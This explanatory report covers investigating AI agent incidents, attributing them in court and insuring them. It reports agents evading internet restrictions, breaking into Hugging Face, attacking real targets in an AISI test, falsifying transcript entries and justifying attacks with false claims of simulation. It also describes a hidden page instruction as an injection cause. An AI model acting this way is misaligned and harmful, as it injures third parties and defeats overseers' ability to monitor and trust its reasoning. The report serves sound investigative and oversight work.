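On the morning after the cold-store accident, the supermarket chain knows that the supplier's food has spoiled and that its agent's account changed a setting at 02:03. It doesn't know what led to the command, or whether the agent will send another one tonight. The investigators have to contain the agent, preserve the evidence, build a timeline, link each action to an agent and its operator, and then find the causes and test them. Mistakes in containing the agent or preserving the evidence can make it impossible to find and test the causes.

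### Containing the agent without losing the evidence

Containment means removing the agent's ability to act by revoking its credentials and cancelling its scheduled runs. It should also include checking whether other agents hold the same permission. Containment should be quick, and outside signals may reveal the problem first. On 28 July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Agents in a cybersecurity test had been acting against real people and organizations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, according to its *Incident Report*.

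Some quick ways to stop an agent also destroy evidence. Resetting its machine can erase the trace, and correcting its instructions can overwrite the version that failed. The chain should first cut off the agent's access, then copy the logs, settings and stored files before anyone repairs anything. It should also ask the agent builder, the warehouse and its insurer in writing to keep their records. The chain should involve its lawyers early, partly because how a company commissions a report can affect whether the report stays confidential.

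The insurer may want a say in the investigation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers approve specialist AI investigators in advance and encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim.

The model is evidence too, because nobody can rerun the task without it. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented outside investigators from querying the model. A deployer is more likely to lose access because the vendor retires an old version, so the deployer should ask the vendor to keep the version it used available.

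### Building a timeline from independent records

The chain should build its timeline from its own log, the warehouse's log, data from the temperature sensor and alarm system, and the supplier's staff records. The clocks behind these records may not match. If the warehouse's clock runs two minutes slow, the temperature will seem to rise before the agent asked for the change. Investigators can correct this by comparing the timestamps of events that appear in both logs.

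The Hugging Face investigation shows how much work this can take. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI models, describes six days of work at OpenAI by two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. The transcripts had only approximate start and end times, so the investigators reconstructed the times of individual actions and checked their method against 20 exact timestamps from OpenAI.

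They also estimated how much their dataset was missing. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the action that had written each one, and concluded that agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant message activity. The chain could likewise pick 100 changes at random from the warehouse's log and look for them in the agent's log. Even if it found all 100, the agent's log could still be missing up to about 3% of the agent's changes, at the 95% confidence level.

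The choice of records can bias the result. METR's first dataset contained about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A broader set led the investigators to revise their report substantially. For example, they learned that a term they had taken for the phase of a project was an agent's name. Some transcripts also contained entries that the agents had falsified. The investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time.

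Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The search found three incidents but missed a group of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in that group. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. A company that tells a court or an insurer that it "found no other incidents" should therefore say what it searched and how.

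### How Hugging Face's intruder turned out to be OpenAI

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company used AI to reconstruct the timeline from a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours rather than days. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it knew what the intruder had done and which credentials had been touched, but not which model had powered the intruder. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement but could not name a suspect.

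OpenAI's records showed what its own agents were doing, but nobody there had connected that activity with Hugging Face. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems. Investigators traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and found that the agents had been storing files in an account at another company. According to OpenAI's technical report, those files included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

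The agents had found some of their credentials exposed on the public internet, so a matching credential alone would have been weak evidence. The matching server name and storage account made coincidence much less likely, and the companies could establish those matches only by comparing their records. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, believes there was "no malicious intent", but questions about liability are expected.

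OpenAI's reconstruction goes back much further than the intrusion:

| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training tried to get around its internet restrictions |
| 26 May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to a cybersecurity test; on-call staff advised that they need not stop it |
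| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had compromised a server, and took it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet and then broke into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to the connection |

OpenAI made the connection 73 days after the first attempt and a week after the intrusion ended. Staff had noticed several parts of the problem before then, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' messages. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says it has no evidence connecting some of the May activity to the later intrusion.

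In a negligence claim, those alerts could matter more than the intrusion. A claimant could use them to argue that OpenAI had reason to foresee further trouble when it resumed testing on 7 July. The company could answer that it had removed the shared credential and blocked the weaknesses it knew about, and that the agents then used a different one.

### The Canadian archive requests

Attribution remained uncertain in a smaller case, where investigators had records from only one side. On 28 May and 9 June 2026, a Portuguese web archive recorded 899 requests to the collection search of Library and Archives Canada, apparently for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen contained attempted attacks. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a report published by the research organization Transluce, describes the attempts as rudimentary and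 apparently unsuccessful. Canada said there was no indication that anyone had compromised its systems, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026).

The requests resembled activity that Transluce had already attributed to OpenAI's agents. They came through the same archive at about the same time and were also aggressive attempts to find obscure information. But Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. Other companies' agents could behave the same way, and because the archive sent the requests, the library's logs may list only the archive as their source.

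The researchers had more evidence in a related American case. On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website through the archive. Over 10,000 contained a tag beginning with "oai", and almost all of these matched a question in a published test of AI search. The tag suggests a link to OpenAI, although anyone could have added it. Confirming the source in either case would require other records, such as the archive's log of who submitted the requests or an AI company's traces from the same day.

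### Separating the causes

Investigators may know whose agent caused the harm without knowing why it happened. The table gives a possible cause in each of four places, and a way to test for each cause.

| Where the cause lies | Possible cause in the cold-store case | What to change in a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It misread a delivery instruction as a temperature setting | Use another model version |
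| Agent's construction | The builder's confirmation step failed | Restore the confirmation step |
| Deployer's settings | The agent could change temperatures | Make its access read-only |
| Outside content | The haulier's page contained a hidden instruction | Remove the instruction from the page |

Investigators can easily stop at the first convincing explanation. OpenAI initially treated the Hugging Face intrusion mainly as a security problem. According to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to models trying to solve hard tasks with strategies their developers did not intend. Repairing the servers would not have addressed that cause.

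The four incidents Anthropic found also had at least two causes. The tests told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. The misconfiguration explains how the model could reach outside systems, but not why it carried on after reaching them. UK AISI likewise examined its own security and the model's behaviour separately. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

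### Testing a cause by running the task again

To test a suspected cause, investigators rerun the task with only one element changed. They should use a copy of the warehouse system so that a second failure does no further damage. They can feed the agent the recorded inputs up to the suspect step and then let it continue. If it takes a different action than it did originally, the recorded responses no longer apply and a simulator has to supply new ones. The longer the rerun continues after that, the more its result depends on the simulator.

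Investigators can check some causes with a single test. For example, the warehouse would have refused the command every time if the agent's access had been read-only. Testing a change to the model, its instructions or the content it reads takes many runs, because the same model can respond differently to the same task. In AISI's cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside its task in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, a single rerun would miss the behaviour about four times in five, and investigators would need 13 reruns to reduce the chance of missing it below 5%.

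Suppose the chain's investigators run the ordering task 100 times with the hidden instruction on the haulier's page and 100 times without it. The agent raises the temperature in 40 of the first set and 2 of the second. The difference is 38 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points. With only ten runs in each set, the agent might have raised the temperature four times with the instruction and never without it. If the instruction made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 9% of the time.

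These results can help decide legal causation. Without the instruction, about 38 of the 40 failures would not have happened, so there is roughly a 95% chance that the instruction was necessary for the actual failure. If removing it had reduced the failures only from 40 to 25, that chance would be 15 out of 40, or 38%. The instruction would still make failures more common, but this would not show that it probably caused this one. To meet the civil standard on this evidence alone, a cause has to more than double the failure rate. The calculation assumes that the instruction never prevents a failure that would otherwise occur.

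Reruns do not divide the loss, because both the hidden instruction and the agent's permission to change temperatures could have been necessary.

A developer could not safely conclude from AISI's results that replacing Mythos 5 would have prevented the unsanctioned actions. AISI ran its test 122 times across several models and found such actions in ten runs. Nine of those runs used Mythos 5 and one was among the 79 runs of other models, which suggests that the choice of model mattered. But when AISI's researchers later recreated the incident in simulations, they found similar problems in other companies' models.

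### What an agent's reasoning can prove

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This written reasoning is usually better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, like the PocketOS agent's, because it existed before the harm and could have influenced the next step. In the Hugging Face case, the METR investigators used such reasoning to show that agents joined the attack even after recognizing that it was outside their tasks.

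An agent's stated reason for an action can still be wrong. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated versions of the AISI incident. Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

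A developer might quote the first kind of statement to show that the model made an honest mistake, while a claimant might quote the second to show that it knew better. Neither statement proves what caused the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications may make models harder to monitor and their behavior in simulations harder to analyze. They advise evaluators to treat harmful conduct as important evidence even when a model's reasoning includes the claim that the situation is simulated.

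Reasoning text is better used to decide what to test. If the ordering agent wrote that the haulier's page required 12°C, investigators can rerun the task several times with and without the page. If the agent raises the temperature just as often without it, its stated reason was probably not the cause.

### Software that assigns responsibility

Long traces take people days to read, so researchers have tried asking language models to find the responsible agent. Who&When, a benchmark published by Shaokun Zhang and colleagues in 2025, contains 184 records of failures by teams of agents. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) reports that the best methods then available identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. When Du and Chen repeated the test with Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, the best scores were 51.1% for the agent and 33.7% for the step. Current models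 may do better, but those scores are too low to decide a legal claim.

Looking for a single culprit gives the wrong answer when several agents share responsibility. Suppose two agents independently raise the temperature of a cold store to 12°C, and either command alone would have spoiled the food. If an investigator reruns the events without one command, then without the other, the food spoils both times, so the test would wrongly clear both agents.

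Du and Chen's system, Audita, handles this in four steps:

1. Each agent signs its messages and identifies the earlier messages it acted on.
2. Audita discards any command whose effect never reached the harmful result.
3. It looks for the smallest set of remaining acts or omissions whose change would have prevented the harm, and reruns the incident to check.
4. It compares each agent's conduct with the duties its operator registered in advance, and reports breach separately from causation.

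An agent's causal score is 1 divided by the total number of events in that set and any other events that the test has to hold fixed. Each of the two agents above therefore scores one half. If two different errors were both necessary, each would score 1. The scores can add up to more than 1, so a court could not use them as percentages of fault.

Du and Chen tested Audita on a team of agents solving school mathematics problems and on simulated accidents based on 42 public records of robot accidents. They measured how far each method's scores were from the correct ones.

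| Method | Error, mathematics team | Average error, simulated accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the whole trace | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Change one step and rerun (as in CausalFlow and Causal Agent Replay, both 2026) | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Average each agent's effect over different combinations (Shapley values) | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 |

A version of Audita that could not see the correct answers to the mathematics problems did slightly better, at 0.159. Of the 145 harmful incidents in that experiment, 138 were caused jointly by one agent that made an error and another that should have corrected it but did not.

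In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita assigned no blame, while language models named a culprit in every run, even when the prompt offered "none" as an answer. An insurer that used a language model to read traces could therefore pursue a claim against a company that had done nothing wrong.

The perfect score on accidents shows only that Audita applies its definition of responsibility accurately, because the correct answers rest on much the same definition. It does not show that a judge would accept that definition. When Du and Chen changed only the registered duties, the findings of fault changed in 69.8% of cases. Someone still has to decide what each agent should have done, and Du and Chen present the output as evidence for courts and insurers, not as a division of legal liability.

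Audita also needs conditions that most deployers lack. An exact rerun requires a fixed model, fixed settings and a system that runs one replay at a time. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, the investigator can get only a statistical estimate from repeated runs. On the Who&When records, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, slightly less often than the language models did. The search time doubles with each additional candidate cause, and Du and Chen have not tried Audita on physical robots or commercial systems.

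### Recovering authorship when the log is missing

Sometimes the only surviving evidence is a finished report or email to which several agents contributed. Nian and colleagues describe a method for such cases that hides a statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words. An investigator with the right key can then estimate which agent wrote each passage.

In tests with teams of four to six agents, the method attributed between 82% and 87% of the text to the right agent. It also recovered most of the boundaries between passages and the order in which the agents contributed. In a harder test with every agent identifier removed, accuracy fell to between 21% and 24%. Other methods reached at most about 4%, but the method was still wrong more than three-quarters of the time, so investigators should treat such a result only as a lead.

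The deployer must also have installed the pattern before the accident. Even then, it identifies who wrote the words but cannot restore an altered log or show whether a person approved the email. It would be little help in the cold-store case, where the key evidence is a command to a thermostat.

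## Using the records in court

Suppose the cold-store supplier sues the supermarket chain in an American federal court. The chain's action log can affect the judgment only if it still exists, the supplier's lawyers obtain it, and it satisfies the rules of evidence.

### Preserving the log

A company must keep relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, even if nobody has threatened one. For the chain, that duty begins the morning it learns that its agent's account changed the temperature and the supplier's food has spoiled. It must then stop any automatic deletion that would erase the records of that run. Before that, it could delete them on its usual schedule unless a statute or contract required otherwise.

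Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic data that a party should have kept but lost because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it. The rule applies only if the data cannot be restored or replaced. If the warehouse's log shows the same command, the court may not need to do anything about the chain's missing entry. Otherwise, the court's powers depend on its findings.

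| What the court finds | What it may do |
|---|---|
| The loss harms the other side's case | Order no more than is needed to cure the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss |
| The company meant to deprive the other side of the data | Presume that the data was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the case against the company |

The presumption in the second row is called an adverse inference. It can decide a case, but even serious carelessness does not justify it. Forgetting to switch off a 30-day deletion schedule looks like carelessness. A court could more easily infer intent if someone deleted the trace by hand the day after the supplier's lawyer wrote.

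The rule covers only electronic information. If the chain threw away a damaged temperature controller, a federal court in Florida would instead apply its appeals court's case law on physical evidence. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida drew this distinction in a case against Walmart.

A model developer that is not a party to the lawsuit generally has no duty to keep records for it. The developer may agree to keep them if the chain asks by letter, but it has to do so only if a contract, a subpoena or another legal duty requires it.

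### Getting logs from the other side

In discovery, when American litigants exchange evidence, the supplier can demand relevant records that the chain possesses or controls, if the demand is proportionate to the case. Many courts treat a company as controlling any data it has a legal right to obtain. A deployer that has negotiated access to its vendor's logs may therefore have to fetch them for its opponent.

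The supplier should ask for the trace of the run, the instructions in force and the permissions the agent held. It should also ask for reports of earlier failures, which could show that the chain had reason to expect this one. A request for "all AI records" invites the objection that it is too broad.

The supplier needs a subpoena under Rule 45 to get records from a model developer that is not a party to the case. The developer can ask the court to narrow or cancel a subpoena that imposes an undue burden or demands trade secrets. Courts rarely block disclosure entirely just because a record contains trade secrets. They can let only the other side's lawyers and experts read the builder's instructions, under an order that forbids using them outside the case.

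Other users' data is harder to protect when a claimant wants records of many runs. In the copyright lawsuits that The New York Times and others brought against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted. She later ordered it to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. The cold-store supplier mainly needs the records of one run, so its request would raise fewer privacy problems. The Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, forbids many online services to give private litigants the content of customers' messages, even under a subpoena. Where the Act applies, the supplier would have to get that content from the customer.

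A party that ignores a disclosure order can be punished even if it eventually complies. CleanTechnica (2025) describes a Florida state case in which the court issued disclosure orders to Tesla in 2023. Tesla produced 123,000 pages of test reports and related material in July 2025, four days before a hearing on sanctions. The court found that Tesla had disregarded the orders wilfully or deliberately, and granted sanctions. The EU's product liability directive similarly lets courts presume a defect when a manufacturer withholds relevant evidence.

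### Getting the log admitted

Authentication means showing that a record is what the party offering it says it is. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low standard, because the judge needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to accept the record as genuine. Three provisions are particularly useful for logs.

| Rule | What the party shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 901(b)(9) | A system produces accurate results | An engineer explains how the warehouse software records each command |
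| 902(13) | An electronic process generated the record | The engineer signs a certificate and need not testify |
| 902(14) | A copy matches the original data | A certificate states that the two files have the same hash fingerprint |

A party must give notice that it is using a certificate so that its opponent can challenge it. The certificate does not prove that the log is right. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, points out that under Rule 902(13) an opponent can still argue that the information is unreliable. Some critics think Rule 901(b)(9) confuses authenticity with accuracy by requiring an "accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reports a warning from the committee's reporter that abolishing the provision could have unintended effects on simple machine records.

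The next obstacle is hearsay, an out-of-court statement that a party uses to prove that its contents are true. Courts usually exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the person who made the statement. Under the federal rules, only a person can make such a statement. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that a location marker and coordinates that Google Earth generated automatically were not hearsay, but that a marker labelled by a person could be. By the same reasoning, the warehouse's automatic entry for 02:03 is not hearsay.

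Logs often contain human statements too. Suppose a manager typed "checked with the warehouse, safe to proceed" into an approval box. The supplier could use the note against the chain as its opponent's own statement. To use the note as proof that the manager had checked, the chain would need a hearsay exception, probably the one for business records. It would have to show that someone with knowledge made the note at about the time of the check, and that keeping such notes was a regular part of its business. The supplier could still defeat the exception by showing that the note was untrustworthy. A report written for a lawsuit is much harder to admit this way. In 1943, the Supreme Court refused to treat a railway engineer's statement about an accident as an ordinary business record.

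An agent's written reasoning is harder to fit into these categories. The text "the haulier requires 12°C" is not a person's statement, so the hearsay rule probably does not exclude it. The supplier can use it to show what the agent wrote before it acted. If a party uses it to prove why the agent acted, or what the haulier required, the judge should ask whether the text is reliable.

### The stalled rule on AI evidence

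The rules are less settled when AI analyses the evidence. Suppose an employee gives the trace to a language model and prints its conclusion that the builder's confirmation step failed. A human expert who reached that conclusion, independently or by relying on the model, would have to satisfy Rule 702, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods. It is unclear whether the rule applies if the employee just reads out the model's answer. *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who says no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Bellin looks for the solution in hearsay law.

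Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's standards to such output. It would not cover ordinary log entries, because recording a command does not require an expert opinion. The version published for comment in August 2025 covered all "machine-generated" evidence, which most commenters thought too broad. Proskauer lists the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, among the critics. The committee's revised draft covers only AI and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced its answer. In exceptional cases, a party could rely on other proof, such as validation tests showing a low error rate. Under the draft's explanatory note, judges would consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce the result.

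That last consideration would be a problem for anyone who used a vendor's model to interpret a trace and can no longer run the same version. In Du and Chen's experiments, the language models tested named a culprit in every simulated accident that was nobody's fault, which suggests why a reliability test is needed.

In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule and chose to consult technical experts at its autumn meeting. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Lawyers and judges have objected, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Ontario is still drafting civil rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. The text was due in November, according to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026).

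The American committee also has a working draft on evidence fabricated with generative AI, which could include a fake log. A party alleging fabrication would first need evidence of it. The other side would then have to show that the record was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901's. A fingerprint of the log left with an outsider on the night of the accident would help meet that standard. The committee is in no hurry to adopt the draft, because only fifteen judges in a federal survey reported having dealt with deepfake issues.

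### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

Britain's Post Office scandal shows the danger of courts trusting computer records too readily. From 1999 Post Office branches used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon showed shortfalls that sub-postmasters, who ran branches under contract, could not explain. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud and false accounting in cases involving Horizon. The Post Office itself brought most of those cases.

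Until 2000, English prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement after the Law Commission criticized it as impractical. Courts then applied the older common-law presumption that a machine was working unless there was evidence that it was not. A defendant therefore had to point to a fault, but in cases that relied on Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence of faults. Lawyers for Seema Misra, who ran a post office, asked repeatedly for more Horizon data before a jury convicted her in 2010 of stealing £74,000 and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

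555 claimants, mostly sub-postmasters, brought a civil case against the Post Office. The decisive records included Fujitsu's Known Error Log, which listed problems its staff had found. The Post Office at first resisted disclosing it. In 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, found that software errors had caused discrepancies in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch data without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, citing the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose.

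A 2024 Act of Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions but did not change the presumption. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a consultation on reforming it in criminal cases, and the presumption was still law when the consultation closed in April. The ministry wanted to avoid making prosecutors prove that every text message or breathalyser reading was reliable. In 2020 a group that included the barrister Paul Marshall and several computer scientists had proposed a compromise, under which a party relying on a computer record would first disclose the system's known errors and how it managed changes. The party would have to prove that the system was reliable only if those documents raised doubts.

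The compromise would work well in cases involving AI agents. A hash chain would not have protected the sub-postmasters, because it would have preserved a false shortfall. Someone against whom an agent's log is used as evidence needs to see the bug reports and recent software changes as well as the log entries.

### The missing crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the record existed but the claimants could not get it for years. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. While he was looking down for a dropped phone, the car ran off the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

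Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* reports that the car automatically sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" of what its cameras had detected, and that Tesla's server confirmed receipt. The car then marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla later told the claimants that it did not have the data. A Tesla engineer testified that someone had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the server copy. Singleton, a law firm summarizing press coverage of the trial, reports that a Tesla manager thought the loss was accidental but could not explain it.

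In 2024 the claimants recovered the Autopilot computer from the Florida Highway Patrol. Tesla proposed switching it on to see what it held. The claimants' consultant, a hacker known as greentheonly, objected because starting the computer could trigger updates that destroyed the data. He worked from a forensic copy instead and within minutes found the relevant data and proof that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along. In an April 2025 order, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida noted that Tesla's system normally indexes snapshots by the car's computer and by trip, which should have made this one easy to find.

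Both sides claimed the recovered data helped them. It showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 miles an hour, the car would reach the pedestrian in about 1.3 seconds. The claimants argued that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending. Tesla answered that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road.

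In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, with Tesla's share about $42.5 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The judge, Beth Bloom, found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but ordered the company to pay for recovering the data. Thadani and Siddiqui quote an anonymous source familiar with Tesla's thinking who believed the dispute had probably affected the verdict significantly. The jurors gave no reasons, so nobody can say how much of the award was due to the crash and how much to Tesla's conduct afterwards.

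Tesla (2025) asked for a new trial, partly because the jury had heard about the missing data. It also argued that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages awarded against it, which would reduce the $200 million punitive award to about $127 million. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Bloom rejected the motion in a decision made public in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. Business groups and an insurers' association support Tesla in a brief the Chamber filed in July.

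### Why a company might prefer not to know

A log can prove its owner's fault. Suppose, using invented odds, that the cold-store supplier would have a 50% chance of winning its $2.4 million from the chain without the chain's log and a 70% chance with it. The chain could also use the log to prove the builder's fault and recover $900,000, or $200,000 if the contract caps the claim.

| | Chain's expected loss |
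|---|---|
| No log | $1.2 million |
| Log, no cap on the claim against the builder | $1.05 million |
| Log, $200,000 cap | $1.54 million |

A vendor's liability cap can therefore give its customers a reason to keep worse records. Insurance may give them a reason to keep better ones, because a policy written for AI losses pays only if the chain can prove what its agent did. A customer also gains less from destroying a log, or not keeping one, when the other side has its own, as the warehouse does here.

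Companies also have a reason to avoid analysing their logs, because they may have to disclose the analysis in court. American law protects confidential communications with lawyers and gives some protection to documents prepared for litigation. It does not protect the underlying facts, so a company cannot make an ordinary action log secret by sending it to its lawyer. A report explaining what went wrong may be protected, but only if the company commissioned it because it expected litigation. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to disclose an investigator's report on a data breach because the bank would have wanted much the same report even without expecting litigation.

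Lawyers have responded by limiting what investigators write. For a 2023 article on how privilege undermines cybersecurity, Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty people who respond to cyberattacks, including lawyers, investigators and insurers. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements and restricted who could see the findings, and that some told them not to write a final report at all. The interviews cannot show how often this happens across the industry, but the same lawyers and investigators are likely to handle many agent incidents. The lawyers' caution conflicts with Trout and colleagues' advice that insurers require forensic reports before settling major claims, because giving a report to an insurer may forfeit the report's protection.

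### What could change the incentive

The threat of an adverse inference discourages a company from destroying a log it already has, but does little to make it create one, because Rule 37(e) concerns data that was lost, not data that the software never recorded. A claimant could argue that running an agent without adequate logs was itself careless, but would still have to show that better logs would have prevented the harm. The argument fails if the logs would only have helped to explain the accident afterwards.

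Mandatory logging removes the choice of whether to keep records, but it works only if the law specifies the fields needed to decide a dispute. The EU's AI Act mostly does not, even for the high-risk systems it covers. A regulator would also have to check the logs before accidents happen, because after a $2.4 million loss, a fine for missing logs may be smaller than the damages the logs would have led to.

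Protected reporting addresses the reluctance to investigate. Trout and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents, together with a voluntary, anonymous database at NIST. They model the database on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots and others report hazards in confidence. That system does not protect reports of accidents, so a similar one for AI would suit near misses better than actual losses such as a spoiled cold store. Trout and colleagues also cite the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data from medical malpractice claims that insurers had already settled. Waiting until a claim closes reduces the risk that a report will be used against the company that supplied it, but delays the lessons by years.

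American evidence law already protects some efforts to learn from accidents. If the chain makes its agent's access read-only after the accident, the supplier cannot use that change to prove that the chain was negligent. Federal law also bars the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but allows its investigators' factual reports. A similar rule for AI incidents could protect a company's analysis of its agent's failure while still requiring the company to hand over the trace.

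## Pricing insurance for agents

Under a general liability policy that doesn't mention AI, the cold-store accident would cost the supermarket chain's insurer $1.95 million. To price that risk, an insurer usually starts from what similar customers have claimed in the past. There is almost no claims history for AI agents, and models change so quickly that it may be out of date by the time insurers have collected it.

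### What goes into a premium

Trout and colleagues give a schematic formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the average cost of a claim, and exposure is the amount of activity that could lead to one. The next two factors adjust the price for the agent's design and the customer's industry. The accumulation loading is an extra charge for the risk that one fault causes losses to many policyholders at once. The table applies the formula to an ordering agent, using invented figures.

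| Factor | Value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 200,000 actions a year | |
| Probability | One claim per 10 million actions | 0.02 claims a year |
| Severity | $1.5 million per claim | $30,000 |
| System specification | × 0.8, because a person approves large orders | $24,000 |
| Sector | × 1.25, because the goods are perishable | $30,000 |
| Accumulation loading | × 1.4 | $42,000 |
| Profit margin, here including expenses | 30% of the premium | $60,000 |

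The probability is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. If the true rate were one claim per 2 million actions, the premium should be $300,000. An insurer with 100 such customers would expect two claims a year at the original rate. If it received two, the 95% confidence interval for the true average would still run from about 0.24 to 7.2 claims a year, a thirtyfold range. More years of claims would narrow that range only if the agents stayed the same.

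Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an agent can complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it increases about eightfold over a one-year policy. As it grows, customers give agents different work, so insurers who price from last year's claims may be relying on data about a product that nobody uses any more.

The insurance firm AIUC estimates that reported incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew by about 350% a year. Over the two years, incidents grew about fourfold and use about twentyfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. AIUC considers the data too noisy for strong conclusions. Meanwhile, the largest losses appear to be growing. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline C$812, whereas the solar company Wolf River Electric has sued Google over false statements in AI search results that allegedly cost it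 contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. If claims became one-fifth as frequent but five times larger, the expected loss per action would not change, but the insurer would need more capital to survive a bad year.

### The loss data so far

The newest study of AI losses covers 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, but deployers, the companies that would buy agent insurance, rarely appear in it (Sellers, 2026, *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, 1 October). It therefore includes almost no companies like PocketOS. Insurers also cannot calculate a frequency from any count of incidents or lawsuits unless they know how many systems ran without causing harm.

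Other collections have similar gaps. MIT's overview of reported incidents uses a language model to classify them. About half are tagged as intentional, and the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) examines 499 incidents and finds that most of them harmed people who had not used the system. That matters for liability insurance, which pays for harm to others, but the study warns that its sample is probably unrepresentative.

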